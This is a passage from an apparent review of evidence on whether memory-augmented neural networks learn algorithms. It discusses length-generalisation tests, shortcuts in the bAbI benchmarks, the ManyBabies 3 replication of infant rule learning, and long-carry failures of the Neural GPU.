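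In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, the largest study of this kind, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) trained 20,910 models on 15 tasks. The Chomsky hierarchy ranks tasks by the memory an automaton needs to solve them: a finite set of states, then a stack, then a tape on which it can reach every cell. The researchers trained the models on lengths 1 to 40, tested them on lengths 41 to 500, and counted a network as generalising if it got at least 90% of the output symbols right. A network that must output a 250-symbol string twice can therefore get 50 symbols wrong and still meet this standard.

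The pattern of results is more persuasive than any one score. The stack network scored 100% on reversing a string but 52.8% on duplicating one, where guessing gives 50%. Theory predicts this difference because a stack returns its contents in reverse order. The network with a tape scored 100% on both tasks. If the networks had relied on shortcuts unrelated to their memory, their results would be unlikely to match its structure so closely. The match was imperfect because the stack network failed one task that a stack should be able to solve, and an LSTM sorted almost perfectly by counting. Still, comparing designs can show that the type of memory matters, even though it cannot identify the algorithm in any one network.

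Delétang and colleagues described success on much longer inputs as strong evidence that a network has learned the correct algorithm. They conceded that they could not strictly claim generalisation to every length without extracting and analysing the automata inside their networks. On some tasks they counted as solved, accuracy fell slightly as the inputs grew, which they attributed to small numerical errors building up.

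Results for the Differentiable Neural Computer were less impressive. Ofner and Kern (2021), in *State-Space Constraints Improve the Generalization of the Differentiable Neural Computer*, trained it on lengths 5 to 15, with 50 memory slots, and tested it on lengths 2 to 100. They recorded the longest input at which the median of ten runs scored above 95%. With the usual LSTM controller, this length was 17 for copying, 23 for sorting and 40 for adding pairs of bits. They suspected that on longer inputs the controller's state drifted into regions it had never reached in training. When they changed the network and its training to make the controller more likely to return to earlier states, the limits rose to 39, 48 and 41.

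Here too, the standard allows errors. If a network copies each item correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will copy a whole sequence of 39 items correctly only about 14% of the time. The measures in these studies do not convert into one another:

| Study | Task | Training inputs | Test inputs | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graves and colleagues | Copying | 1–20 vectors | Up to 120 | Plotted examples |
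| Joulin and Mikolov | Counting | *n* below 20 | *n* up to 60 | Values of *n* handled correctly |
| Rae and colleagues | Associative recall | Up to 10,000 | 200,000 | Cost compared with chance |
| Suzgun and colleagues | Brackets | 2–50 symbols | 52–100 | Strings with every prediction right |
| Delétang and colleagues | 15 tasks | 1–40 symbols | 41–500 | Output symbols correct, on average |
| Ofner and Kern | Seven tasks | 5–15 items | 2–100 | Longest input with a median score above 95% |

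### Failed replications and unlucky runs

Graves and colleagues did not publish the code for the Neural Turing Machine, and other programmers struggled to reproduce it. Collier and Beel (2018), in *Implementing Neural Turing Machines*, found seven open-source implementations. The programmers of three versions reported that training sometimes failed because the gradients, which guide each adjustment of the parameters, became undefined. Others reported slow learning or gave no figures for speed.

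The published description does not specify several details, including what the memory contains before the first input. Five of the seven versions filled it with random values. Collier and Beel compared this with a small constant and with starting values that the network learns, using ten runs of each. On the copy task, networks that started from the constant learned about 3.5 times faster than those with learned values, and networks with random values did not solve the task in the time allowed. The choice of starting values could therefore determine whether a network appeared able to learn to copy.

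With the constant, Collier and Beel's version learned copying, repeat-copying and associative recall about as fast as the original. However, they tested it only on the range of lengths used in training, which was 1 to 20 vectors for copying, so their replication does not cover the original result on longer sequences.

Even when the code works, results vary between runs. Suzgun and colleagues also trained a simplified Neural Turing Machine on strings with two kinds of bracket. Over ten runs, its scores on the longer strings ranged from 0 to 100%, with a median of 99.91% and a mean of 68.73%. On a palindrome task, where the second half of a string must mirror the first, only three of 90 runs succeeded when each memory slot held a single number. When each slot held five numbers, the networks learned the task with almost full accuracy. A researcher who tried only the smaller slots might have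 concluded that these designs cannot learn palindromes.

Rae and colleagues reported both the best run and the average on the bAbI question-answering tasks, because they considered the best of 15 runs a noisy basis for comparison. Their Differentiable Neural Computer failed four of the 20 tasks in its best run and 8.2 on average. Their sparse version failed one in its best run and 4.1 on average.

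Delétang and colleagues reported the best of ten seeds in their main results and put means and variances in an appendix. They argued that the maximum better indicates whether a design can learn the right algorithm at all. That is sensible for their question, but the maximum is a poor measure of how often training succeeds. If each run has a one in ten chance of learning the task, the best of ten runs will succeed 65% of the time. If the chance is one in three, the figure is 98%. A perfect best score is therefore good evidence that training can find a solution that passes the test, but it is a poor guide to how the next trained network will perform.

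### Six tasks in 2026

Faria and Candido Junior (2026) still use the argument from longer inputs in *Parallelizable Neural Turing Machines*, where they count a network as having learned an algorithm if it consistently solves larger instances than it saw in training. Their new design, the P-NTM, has no lookup by content. Its heads only step along the memory, and their actions depend on the current input, not on what the network has just read. A computer can therefore process all positions of a sequence at once, which made the P-NTM up to 18.5 times faster than the standard design. In the tests, a simple recurrent layer in front of the P-NTM supplied some information about earlier symbols.

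Faria and Candido Junior also fixed a numerical error in the standard Neural Turing Machine. When the exponent in its sharpening step is large, the computer can round every term to zero and then divide by zero, which produces undefined numbers like those that had disrupted earlier implementations. They avoided this by doing the calculation with logarithms.

They took their six tasks from Delétang and colleagues: parity, tracking a position on a cycle of five places, reversing a string, duplicating a string, arithmetic modulo 5 and binary addition. For each task and design, they trained ten networks with different seeds on inputs of length 1 to 40, for up to 500,000 batches of 128 examples. They tested each network on 128 random inputs at every length from 41 to 120. An answer counted as correct only if every symbol was right, which is much stricter than requiring 90% of symbols to be right.

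The best Neural Turing Machine and the best P-NTM scored 1.00 on all six tasks, while no LSTM scored above 0.14 on any of them and no transformer above 0.65. But only 21 of the 60 Neural Turing Machine runs (35%) and 33 of the 60 P-NTM runs (55%) were perfect. The P-NTM was perfect more often, but its mean accuracy was lower (0.93 against 0.97) because its failures were worse. By the criterion of consistent success, most of the Neural Turing Machines had not learned the algorithm.

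The test used 128 random inputs at each of 80 lengths, 10,240 in total. If a network passes them all, the zero-failure bound puts its error rate below about 0.03% with 95% confidence, provided that later inputs are also random and spread evenly over the same lengths. For any single length, such as 120, the bound is 2.3% because there were only 128 tests. Allowing for the fact that the run was chosen as the best of ten raises these bounds to about 0.05% and 4%. A perfect run is therefore good evidence for a distributional claim, but only about lengths 41 to 120.

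A run that is perfect up to length 120 may or may not fail at longer lengths, such as 150. Over all its tests, a perfect parity network wrote 824,320 symbols without an error. If every symbol carried the same independent risk of error, that risk would be below about four in a million, and the network would get a string of 10,000 symbols entirely right at least 96% of the time. The failed runs are a reason to doubt that assumption. With a constant risk, accuracy would decline gradually, so a network scoring 99% at length 50 would score about 98% at length 100. But many P-NTM runs were nearly perfect just beyond length 40 and then fell to zero accuracy somewhere between 70 and 120.

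The way the P-NTM moves its heads suggests how performance could drop suddenly as inputs get longer. The P-NTM has no sharpening step, but at test time Faria and Candido Junior set any part of a shift below 0.01 to zero. A shift of 0.995 forward and 0.005 in place therefore becomes a move of exactly one slot, while a shift of 0.98 forward and 0.02 in place is left uncorrected. After 40 of these uncorrected shifts, the correct slot still has the largest share of the head's weighting, at 45%, and the slot behind it has 36%. After 120, the correct slot has 9%, and the slot two places back has the largest share, at 26%. Faria and Candido Junior suggest that the threshold may not fully stop errors from accumulating.

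In three of the tasks, the required answer includes intermediate steps. For parity, the network writes the running parity after every input symbol, and for modular arithmetic it writes three symbols of working at each step. During training, it also received the correct previous symbol each time instead of its own output. The intermediate steps make the test harder to pass by luck, since one wrong symbol makes the whole answer wrong, but they also reveal much of the procedure. A perfect score on parity therefore shows that the network can extend a calculation spelled out in its training examples, but not that it could have found the calculation from strings and final answers alone.

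Faria and Candido Junior acknowledge that the P-NTM may perform poorly when the intermediate steps are missing, sparse or noisy. They propose combining it with a newer kind of recurrent network from the DeltaNet family. Like the Titans architecture, these networks update their memory by gradient steps as they process the input. The two researchers cite work suggesting that DeltaNet models can learn regular languages, the tasks that need only a finite set of states, while still processing a sequence in parallel. Adding such a model could let the P-NTM track its state internally instead of writing it out.

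### Enlarging the memory for the test

A long input may not fit in the memory that a network had during training. Faria and Candido Junior trained with 96 memory slots and tested with 256, and the best runs of both designs handled the change. Their result is more impressive because a procedure that relied on having exactly 96 slots would probably have failed.

Other networks have failed in the same way. Ofner and Kern enlarged the memory of their trained Differentiable Neural Computers from 50 slots to 500, which the design is meant to allow. With the LSTM controller, the longest input that the median run could copy fell from 17 to 10, although the longest it could add rose from 40 to 60. The version with a feedforward controller had copied sequences of up to 41 items, but with 500 slots its median score did not exceed 95% at any tested length, including the lengths it had trained on. Ofner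 and Kern concluded that both versions had largely learned strategies that depended on the size of the memory.

Lookup by content can introduce a dependence on memory size. Suppose that one slot matches the key perfectly, the others have a similarity of zero, and the key strength is 5. The matching slot then gets 75% of the weighting in a memory of 50 slots, but only 23% in a memory of 500, because every extra slot takes a small share. With a key strength of 10, it would still get 98% in the larger memory. Both key strengths can give correct answers in the small memory, so training there does little to favour the higher one, which would still work in the larger memory.

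The networks that Ofner and Kern trained to revisit earlier controller states did much better on some tasks. Their limit rose from 39 to 150 for copying and from 41 to 400 for adding. For sorting it fell from 48 to 15, although accuracy then stayed at about 90% almost up to the new memory limit. The best runs with the ordinary LSTM controller also kept working in the larger memory on copying and adding. Training could therefore produce a procedure that did not depend on the number of slots, although most runs did not.

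## Evidence from question answering and grammar-like rules

Researchers have used controls to test two inferences about what networks learn, and most of the results weaken them. The first is that a network can reason if it correctly answers questions about new stories. This seems plausible because a new story can require a new combination of steps, whereas a longer sequence makes the network repeat the same steps more often. The second is that a network has learned the rule behind a pattern if it can continue the pattern with syllables that were not in its training data.

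### From sixteen failed tasks to none

Each of the 20 bAbI tasks has a name such as "counting", "basic deduction" or "path finding", so a list of passed tasks looks like a list of abilities. The pass mark of 95% also made progress easy to follow. Henaff, Weston and colleagues (2016), in *Tracking the World State with Recurrent Entity Networks*, compared six memory-augmented networks trained with 10,000 questions per task, ten times as many as in the smaller version of the data:

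| Network | Failed tasks | Mean error |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Turing Machine | 16 | 20.1% |
| Dynamic Neural Turing Machine | 9 | 12.8% |
| End-to-End Memory Network | 3 | 4.2% |
| Differentiable Neural Computer | 2 | 3.8% |
| Dynamic Memory Network (improved version) | 1 | 2.8% |
| Recurrent Entity Network | 0 | 0.5% |

The last of these was their own design. It has a fixed number of memory slots, each with a key $w_j$ that stays the same after training and a content $h_j$ that changes as the network reads. For each sentence, which the network encodes as a vector $s_t$, a gate determines how much of a new value $\tilde{h}_j$ to add to each slot:

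$$g_j = \sigma(s_t^\top h_j + s_t^\top w_j), \qquad h_j \leftarrow h_j + g_j\,\tilde{h}_j$$

A slot's gate opens if the sentence matches either the slot's content or its key. Suppose one slot represents Mary and another represents a ball. "Mary picked up the ball" matches both keys, so the network updates both slots, and the ball's slot then contains some information about Mary. "Mary went to the garden" opens Mary's slot through its key and the ball's slot through its content, even though it doesn't mention the ball. Henaff and colleagues gave this as an example of what a well-trained network could do. A network that worked this way would answer nearly every question correctly, but a low error rate is not enough to show that their network worked this way.

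Henaff and colleagues nevertheless described the network as reasoning while it reads. They supported this with a second task, in which two agents move around a 10 × 10 grid and the network must report where both end up. After training on 1 to 20 moves, the network had an error rate of 0% at 40 moves, 1% at 50 and 8% at 80. In their view, success beyond the training range suggests that a network has learned the dynamics of its world. Like the copying results, this result supports a distributional claim over a limited range of lengths.

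Passing a bAbI task is a weaker result than a list of solved tasks suggests. A network can get 50 of the 1,000 test questions wrong and still pass, so one that relies on a shortcut that fails on one story in 25 will usually pass.

A network can also fail a task because ordinary training does not find a solution that the network is able to represent. In the basic induction task, a network might read that Brian and Julius are lions and that Julius is white, then be asked what colour Brian is. Five of the six networks in the table got about half of these questions wrong. Yet Sukhbaatar and colleagues had already cut the End-to-End Memory Network's error on this task from 53.6% to 1.6%, with only 1,000 training questions, by leaving the softmax out of the memory layers for the first part of training.

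Some of the individual bAbI results are better evidence of the network's procedure than the total scores are. Sukhbaatar and colleagues also varied the number of hops, or reads from memory. With one hop, the error was 0.8% on questions that depend on one sentence and 62.0% on questions that depend on two. A second hop cut the error on two-sentence questions to 15.6%, as we would expect if the network first finds who has an object and then finds where that person is. The match is imperfect, because a third hop did not help with questions that depend on three sentences (33.1% error, against 31.6% with two hops).

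### What the stories give away

Wang, Sudoh and colleagues (2016) doubted the benchmark early on. In *Reading Comprehension using Entity-based Memory Networks*, they pointed out that anyone who worked out the simulation's rules could easily score 100%. They concluded that comprehension alone could not explain the good scores of memory networks, including their own. The networks might partly be learning the simulation's entities and rules from the text.

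This objection matters little for a claim about bAbI alone. A network that had recovered all the simulation's rules would answer every bAbI question correctly, so the functional claim would be true of it. The objection does apply to extending the claim from bAbI to reading in general, where there is no short list of rules to recover.

A further problem is that bAbI's world is small. Banino, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2020), in *MEMO*, noted that the training and test sets share repetitions and features that networks can exploit. For example, with four characters and six places, a story of two movements has at most $(4 \times 6)^2 = 576$ versions, ignoring the choice of verb. Many of the shortest test stories may therefore appear in a training set of 10,000 questions, so these stories would not show whether a network had learned a rule or memorised the answers.

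In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?* (2018), Divyansh Kaushik and Zachary Lipton measured how well question-answering networks could score without the information they were supposed to use. They trained the networks on altered versions of several benchmarks. They withheld the question by pairing each passage with a random question while keeping the original answer, and withheld the passage by scrambling it. For bAbI they used a key-value memory network, a close relative of the End-to-End Memory Network. Without the question, it scored above 50% on 14 of the 20 tasks, and on some it matched the network that had both the question and the story.

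A score of 50% is less remarkable on some bAbI tasks than on others, since several have yes-or-no questions. In a story where Mary moves to the bathroom and then John moves to the hallway, a network that always names the last place mentioned will be right about half the time if the question is equally likely to concern either of them. Scores in this range mainly show that bAbI results should be judged against a baseline well above zero. The problem is more serious on tasks where the network did equally well without the question, because a high score there is no evidence that a network combines the question with the story.

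### New wording and new questions

Another way to test for a rule is to change something that should not affect the answer. In *Challenging Neural Dialogue Models with Natural Data* (2017), Igor Shalyminov, Arash Eshghi and Oliver Lemon did this with the bAbI dialogues, a separate set of restaurant-booking tasks from the same laboratory. They added hesitations, restarts and self-corrections to the customers' lines and called the result bAbI+. A customer might ask for a table for four, then say "no, sorry, for six".

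The End-to-End Memory Network became much less accurate at working out what the customer wanted. It could in principle learn to handle the new constructions, but only with an impractical amount of training data. A parser with a hand-built grammar interpreted both versions perfectly.

The distributional claim about clean dialogues still holds, since the network did well on them, but the claim that it had learned to extract a booking from what a customer says does not, because speakers correct themselves all the time. Errors on the two kinds of change have different implications. A hesitation doesn't change the meaning, so an error there suggests that the network depended on the exact wording. A self-correction does change the request, and a network trained only on clean dialogues has had no chance to learn that "no, sorry" cancels what came before.

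In *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering* (2018), Aida Nematzadeh and colleagues kept the simple bAbI style but asked about beliefs. Their tasks follow a classic experiment with children, in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. Some questions are about reality (where the marble is), some are about belief (where Sally will look for it), and others are about what one character thinks another believes. To answer them all, a network has to track several conflicting versions of the world.

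The researchers tested several memory-augmented networks, including the End-to-End Memory Network and the Recurrent Entity Network, and all of them failed on questions about beliefs. Passing all 20 bAbI tasks therefore does not demonstrate a general ability to reason about stories. The Recurrent Entity Network may still be able to track where things are, which is all that most bAbI tasks require, but a second finding counts more heavily against that narrower claim. Accuracy fell notably when the researchers inserted random sentences into the test stories, although a network that updated only the relevant entities should have been able to ignore those sentences.

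Matthew Le, Y-Lan Boureau and Maximilian Nickel showed in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering* (2019) that regularities in the data also allowed a model to solve the belief tasks without representing beliefs. For example, if every story about a false belief has its sentences in the same order, a model can learn which sentence contains the answer. Models that had succeeded on the earlier tasks failed on their new dataset, which controlled for such regularities. Tasks used as a control can therefore need controls themselves, especially when a program generates the stories from a few templates.

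### Linking facts stored in separate slots

Banino and colleagues designed a task that networks could not solve by remembering recurring stories. They took chains of randomly chosen photographs, such as A–B–C, and stored each neighbouring pair in its own memory slot. With three photographs per chain, the memory held 16 chains, or 32 pairs. The network then saw one photograph as a cue and had to choose which of two others came from the same chain.

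In direct questions, the model was given A and had to choose B, which was in the same slot. In inference questions, it was given A and had to choose C, which never appeared with A but shared the partner B. The wrong choice came from the same position in another stored chain, so the model could not rule it out by its position or by whether it was in memory. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The test photographs did not appear in training.

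| Photographs per chain | Pair in question | End-to-End Memory Network | Differentiable Neural Computer | MEMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A–B (direct) | 98.2% | 98.6% | 99.8% |
| 3 | A–C | 61.0% | 96.9% | 98.3% |
| 4 | A–B (direct) | 96.3% | 94.3% | 99.6% |
| 4 | A–C | 48.7% | 49.4% | 98.9% |
| 5 | A–B (direct) | 95.7% | 98.9% | 99.2% |
| 5 | A–E | 48.3% | 48.8% | 84.5% |

Banino and colleagues proposed MEMO, a network that stores the items in a fact separately, learns how to weight them and learns when to stop reading. An End-to-End Memory Network instead adds up the items' vectors before storing them. On chains of three, MEMO scored above 90% only with both the separate items and its revised attention mechanism.

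The two older architectures had passed 17 and 18 of the 20 bAbI tasks. When Banino and colleagues trained new networks with these architectures on their own task, the networks could retrieve a stored pair almost perfectly but could not connect two pairs on longer chains. This weakens the claim that success on bAbI shows a general ability to combine separately stored facts. It does not show what procedure the original bAbI networks used, because Banino and colleagues did not test them.

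Longer chains of inference alone do not explain the failure either. Connecting A to C takes two steps whether the chain has three items or four, yet the Differentiable Neural Computer scored 96.9% with chains of three and 49.4% with chains of four. The design can therefore learn the inference, but it did not do so when trained with more pairs in memory and more kinds of question to learn.

In a second task, the networks had to find the shortest path between two points, by way of two intermediate points, in a random graph of 20 points with five outgoing links each. The End-to-End Memory Network named the second intermediate point correctly 43% of the time when the researchers supplied the correct first one, but only 22.3% of the time, close to chance, when it had to continue from its own answer. The 43% figure measures one step with help, and reading it as the success rate for finding paths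 would nearly double the network's apparent ability.

MEMO also passed all 20 bAbI tasks. Its results on the photographs are good evidence for a distributional claim about inference from new material. They are less informative about the model's procedure, because one trained MEMO network solved the three-photograph task in three reads and another in seven, with the same accuracy but very different patterns of attention.

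### Transfer to new knowledge bases

The best evidence that Memory Networks can reason comes from formal logic. *On the Generalization Capability of Memory Networks for Reasoning* (Ebrahimi, Sarker and colleagues, 2019) used knowledge bases written in RDFS, a simple language for stating facts as triples of subject, relation and object. For example, if Rex is a dog and dogs are a kind of animal, it follows that Rex is an animal. An End-to-End Memory Network stored the triples, read from memory ten times and output yes or no for whether another triple followed from them.

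A logical argument, such as the one about Rex, remains valid when its names are replaced consistently. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore used a program to replace the names in every knowledge base with arbitrary symbols from one fixed list, leaving only RDFS's own vocabulary unchanged. The network could no longer rely on what it had learned about particular names.

After training on one collection of knowledge bases, the network scored 96% on another collection from real sources, against 43% for the same network without the renaming. This is strong evidence against one shortcut, memorising the entities and facts of the training data. On a test set from a completely different domain, the scores were 69% with the renaming and 61% without it. On artificial data that required long chains of inference, they were 52% and 48%.

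The last result suggests that the network had not learned to apply the rules of inference repeatedly, as a logician or a conventional program would. The 96% may also be partly due to how Ebrahimi and colleagues made the false examples. They shuffled the entities in triples at random and removed any triples that followed from the knowledge base. Some shuffled triples may look wrong whatever the knowledge base contains, for instance if an individual appears where only a category makes sense. A network could reject these without any inference. False examples that were well formed and nearly followed from the knowledge base would be a harder test.

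### BABILong

In 2024, Yuri Kuratov, Aydar Bulatov and colleagues published BABILong, which tests long memory by scattering the sentences of a bAbI story through long passages from books. They found that popular language models made effective use of only 10–20% of the text they could take in, and did worse as questions required more reasoning. Recurrent memory transformers did best on very long texts. These networks read a text in segments and pass a small set of memory vectors from each segment to the next. After further training on the task, they could process up to 50 million tokens, or word fragments.

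Researchers still used the benchmark in 2025 to test new memory designs. The Titans paper reports results on it, and the paper on its successor, ATLAS, reports about 80% accuracy at ten million tokens. The scores of language models from 2024 are weak evidence of how current ones would perform.

BABILong makes the relevant facts harder to find but keeps bAbI's other weaknesses. Its stories come from the same simulation, and a network trained on the task can learn the simulation's regularities. A plain sentence about Mary going to the kitchen also stands out in a novel, so a network may pick out the relevant sentences by their style before it knows the question. A high score is therefore better evidence that a network can retain and retrieve facts over a long text than that it can reason with them.

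### The training space

Many of these controls show that a network depends on details of its training data that would not matter if it had learned a rule. Psychologists had been arguing about the same problem since the 1990s, using simple patterns with rules that can be stated in a few words.

In 1999, Gary Marcus and colleagues played two minutes of synthetic speech to seven-month-old infants. One group heard three-syllable sequences in the pattern ABA, such as "ga ti ga", and the other heard ABB, such as "ga ti ti". All the infants then heard new syllables in both patterns, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe". As Visser, Geambasu and colleagues (2026) recount in *ManyBabies 3*, 15 of the 16 infants in the first experiment listened longer to the unfamiliar pattern, by 40% on average.

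The researchers then ruled out two shortcuts. In the first experiment, the consonants in ABA triplets had followed a pattern of their own (voiced, unvoiced, voiced), so a second experiment used different syllables. ABB contains an immediate repetition and ABA does not, so a third experiment compared ABB with AAB, both of which contain one. The infants again distinguished the patterns. Marcus and colleagues concluded that infants can learn rules about variables, such as "the third item is the same as the first", that apply whatever the items are.

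Marcus and colleagues contrasted the infants with a simple recurrent network, an early design with no separate memory. The network learned to predict the next syllable in the training triplets but failed with new syllables. Marcus had already offered an explanation in 1998 based on the training space, his term for the set of inputs whose features all take values that occurred in training. Alhama and Zuidema (2019), in *A review of computational models of basic rule learning*, illustrate this with three-feature items. Suppose the training items are [1, 1, 1], [1, 0, 0] and [1, 0, 1]. The new item [1, 1, 0] is inside the training space because each feature took that value in training. The item [0, 1, 0] is outside it because the first feature was never 0.

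Suppose a network must repeat each item it is given, and its first output is $\sigma(wx + b)$, where $x$ is the first feature of the input. In training, $x$ is always 1, so the correct output is always 1 and gradient descent changes $w$ and $b$ by the same amount at every step. If both start at 0 and reach 3, the output is $\sigma(6) = 0.998$ when $x$ is 1. When $x$ is 0, the output is $\sigma(3) = 0.953$, which still rounds to 1. The network has learned to output 1 rather than to copy $x$, because both give the same result on every training example.

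The way a researcher encodes the syllables can therefore determine the result. If each syllable has its own input and output unit, the units for new syllables are always 0 in training, and an ordinary network will never predict the new syllables. If the units stand for phonetic features that several syllables share, a new syllable may fall inside the training space.

The same idea shows a limit of the copying experiments with Neural Turing Machines, which did not test vectors outside the training space. The training vectors were random, so each of the eight bits took both values and every possible vector was inside that space, even in longer sequences. A separate memory would not by itself let a network handle inputs outside the space, because trained weights determine what the controller writes and how the network turns what it reads into an output. Ebrahimi and colleagues' renaming solves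 this problem by replacing every unfamiliar name with a symbol from the training vocabulary, but a program outside the network does the renaming.

### Telling two patterns apart

Marcus's argument prompted a long series of network models meant to reproduce the infants' behaviour. Alhama and Zuidema reviewed the best-known ones and found that most studies had tested whether a model responded differently to the two patterns, not whether it had learned the rule. The infant experiments are ambiguous in the same way, since infants could respond differently to the two patterns without having learned the rule.

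A learner can tell the patterns apart using an incomplete rule. If it was trained on ABA, it might notice only that neighbouring syllables always differ. It would then correctly treat "wo fe fe" as unfamiliar, but it would accept "wo fe ga", which does not follow the ABA rule. Adding triplets of three different syllables to the test would expose this shortcut.

Several models in the review show that a network can have one of the two abilities without the other. Altmann and Dienes built a recurrent network whose predictions were closer to the correct syllable for the familiar pattern than for the other. Marcus replied that when the most active output unit was taken as the network's answer, the answers switched back and forth between the two patterns. Shultz's network distinguished the patterns in the original experiment, but Vilcu and Hadley found that it could not with other sounds.

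Alhama and Zuidema made exceptions for three models that had been tested for the rule itself, but the designers of all three had supplied the concept of sameness. One model had units that detected whether two syllables matched. Another was given the positions of matching syllables during training. The third chose among ready-made rules, including the correct ones. These models show that a system can use the concept of sameness when it is supplied, but they leave open how a network could learn it.

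Alhama and Zuidema had measured the gap directly a year earlier in *Pre-Wiring and Pre-Training* (2018). They used an echo state network, a recurrent network in which training changes only the output weights. They added a delay line, a series of layers that copy each input forward so that recent syllables remain available. They tried 600 combinations of settings and tested the networks on 25 triplets of new syllables. After training on ABB, 57.5% of the combinations did significantly better on ABB than on ABA, which meets the usual standard for success.

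Even with the best settings, the networks rarely predicted the correct third syllable more than 20% of the time for ABB, or 12% for ABA. A network can reliably tell the patterns apart while getting most familiar triplets wrong, for example if it is right on 20% of familiar triplets and 5% of unfamiliar ones.

Alhama and Zuidema then trained the networks in 100 rounds, replacing two of the eight training syllables after each round. Accuracy on the test syllables, which never appeared in training, became high for both patterns. Without the delay line, accuracy stayed near zero for ABA and mostly around 20% for ABB. They argued that the steady supply of new syllables pushed the network towards a general solution. The new syllables may also have enlarged the training space by adding new combinations of phonetic features, which would make the result a weaker counterexample to Marcus.

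This work provides little evidence about memory-augmented networks. The 2018 paper compares the delay line with the memory cell of an LSTM, and the review mentions Neural Turing Machines only as a promising way to learn from a few examples, as the infants apparently did. The closest model in the review is by Dominey and Ramus, who gave a recurrent network a separate store for the last five syllables. It responded to the two patterns as the infants had, but a built-in component compared each new syllable with the stored ones. Alhama and Zuidema point out that a network with such a store might learn to make the comparison itself, but they are suggesting an experiment, and the Dominey and Ramus model does not test the idea.

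### Can infants do it?

The comparison with infants has since become much less secure. Visser and colleagues repeated the experiment in 30 laboratories, with infants aged 5 to 12 months and new recordings of syllables that suit many languages. They published their plan in advance and analysed data from 650 infants. On the first test trial, the infants looked for an average of 7.3 seconds when they heard the familiar pattern and 7.7 when they heard the other. On the last trial, they averaged 5.3 seconds for the familiar pattern and 4.9 for the other.

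Over all trials, there was no significant difference. In a Bayesian analysis, which can support the absence of an effect, the data were about 30 times more probable if there was no effect than if there was one. Only one of the 31 samples showed a significant effect on its own, and chance would produce one or two. Age, exposure to several languages and the method of measuring attention made no significant difference to the result.

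Visser and colleagues call their study a conceptual replication because they changed the syllables and widened the age range, so the original effect may depend on its particular conditions. However, they cite an exact replication with 96 infants in four Dutch laboratories that found no effect, and they found none in the 19 English-learning infants in their own study who most closely matched the original group. A meta-analysis of 91 earlier studies did find a small average effect, but results varied widely between studies, and such analyses tend to give larger effects than replications planned in advance.

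The null result removes the reason for treating the infants' performance as a standard that networks must meet. A network that fails to tell ABA from ABB no longer falls short of a well-established human ability, and a model that reproduces the original difference in looking times may be reproducing an effect that most infants do not show. The null result does not prove that infants cannot learn the rule, because looking time measures a preference, and an infant could recognise both patterns without preferring to listen to either.

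Neither Marcus's argument about the training space nor the rule itself depends on the infant data. For any new A and B, the correct continuation of "A B" under ABA is A, so a researcher can score a network's predictions without comparing them with human responses. A convincing test would use syllables with feature values that never occurred in training, require the network to predict the exact third syllable, and include triplets such as "wo fe ga" that break the rule without repeating a syllable.

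## Evidence from inputs chosen to expose shortcuts

A triplet such as "wo fe ga" is a useful test because a learner that knows only part of the ABA rule will accept it. A tester can choose inputs for an algorithm in the same way, by finding a step that random inputs rarely need. A structured input is one that needs that step. For addition, the step is a long carry, and in 2016 inputs with long carries showed that networks that had seemed able to add numbers of any length could not.

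### The Neural GPU

Kaiser and Sutskever (2015), in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*, introduced the Neural GPU, a network for arithmetic. Its only memory is its state, a grid of cells that is four cells wide and as long as the input. Each cell holds 24 numbers. The network writes the whole input into the first column, updates all the cells simultaneously, once for each input symbol, and then reads the answer from the first column.

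Each update of the grid $s$ has the form

$$s \leftarrow u \odot s + (1-u) \odot \tanh(U * (r \odot s) + B)$$

The asterisk stands for a convolution, which computes a new value for each cell from that cell and its neighbours, using the same parameters $U$ everywhere on the grid. The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The gates $u$ and $r$ are numbers between 0 and 1, also computed from the grid. $u$ controls how much of its old content a cell keeps, and $r$ controls how much of that content is used to compute the new value. Information moves only between nearby cells in one update, but longer inputs get more updates, so there are always enough to pass a carry from one end of a number to the other.

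Kaiser and Sutskever trained Neural GPUs on binary numbers of up to 20 bits. The best networks got every bit right in every test of addition and multiplication, with numbers of up to 2,000 bits. Usually only a few of the 729 networks in each search did this well. Still, perfect answers on inputs 100 times longer than those in training were the best length generalisation anyone had reported for multiplication.

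### Why random sums hide the problem

Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016), in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, found that their networks got more than 99% of long random additions entirely right. But when they tested sums chosen to have long carries, the networks typically failed if a carry had to travel more than about 20 bits.

The sum 01111 + 00001 = 10000 helps show why random tests had missed this. The rightmost column contains two 1s, so it starts a carry. The next three columns each contain exactly one 1, so they pass the carry on. A column with two 0s stops a carry, and a column with two 1s starts a new one whether or not a carry arrives. In a random sum, a column therefore starts a carry with probability 1/4 and passes one on with probability 1/2.

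A carry that spans at least $k$ columns starts in one column and continues through the next $k-1$. In a sum of two random $n$-bit numbers, it can start in $n-k+1$ places, so the expected number of such carries is

$$(n-k+1) \times \frac{1}{4} \times \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{k-1}$$

When two random 100-bit numbers are added, the expected number of carries that run for 20 bits or more is $81 \times 1/4 \times 1/2^{19}$, or about 0.00004. A test of 10,000 random additions would therefore contain about 0.4 such carries on average, with a 68% chance of containing none. A network that failed on all of them would still have an accuracy of about 99.996%. A tester who chooses the input can produce a 20-bit carry with one sum, such as a row of twenty 1s plus 1.

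Longer random inputs do little more to test long carries. By the same formula, the longest carry in a random sum is typically about six bits for 100-bit numbers and about ten for 2,000-bit numbers, because each doubling of the length adds only about one bit. Length tests therefore exercise some parts of an addition procedure far more than others.

### Networks that broke at seven digits and at 112

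Long carries are rarer still in decimal addition, where a column passes a carry on only if its two digits add to 9, which happens with probability 1/10. Price and colleagues trained a decimal addition network with 1,121 different seeds and recorded the carry length at which each one began to fail more than half the time. For 94% of the networks, that length was between seven and nine digits. Another 5.5% lasted to at least 33 digits, 1% to at least 52, and the best one to 112.

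Random tests would hardly distinguish these groups. A carry of seven or more digits occurs in about one in 24,000 random sums of 100-digit numbers, so a network that failed on all such sums could still score 99.996%. A carry of 33 or more digits occurs in about one in $3 \times 10^{30}$. The networks differed only in their seeds, yet one could carry more than ten times as far as most of the others.

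Training more networks and keeping the best is impractical. Price and colleagues estimated that finding a network that could carry 1,000 digits would take 200 million attempts. A power law fitted to the percentages above gives between one and two million, which is still far too many, and even the best network would have a limit.

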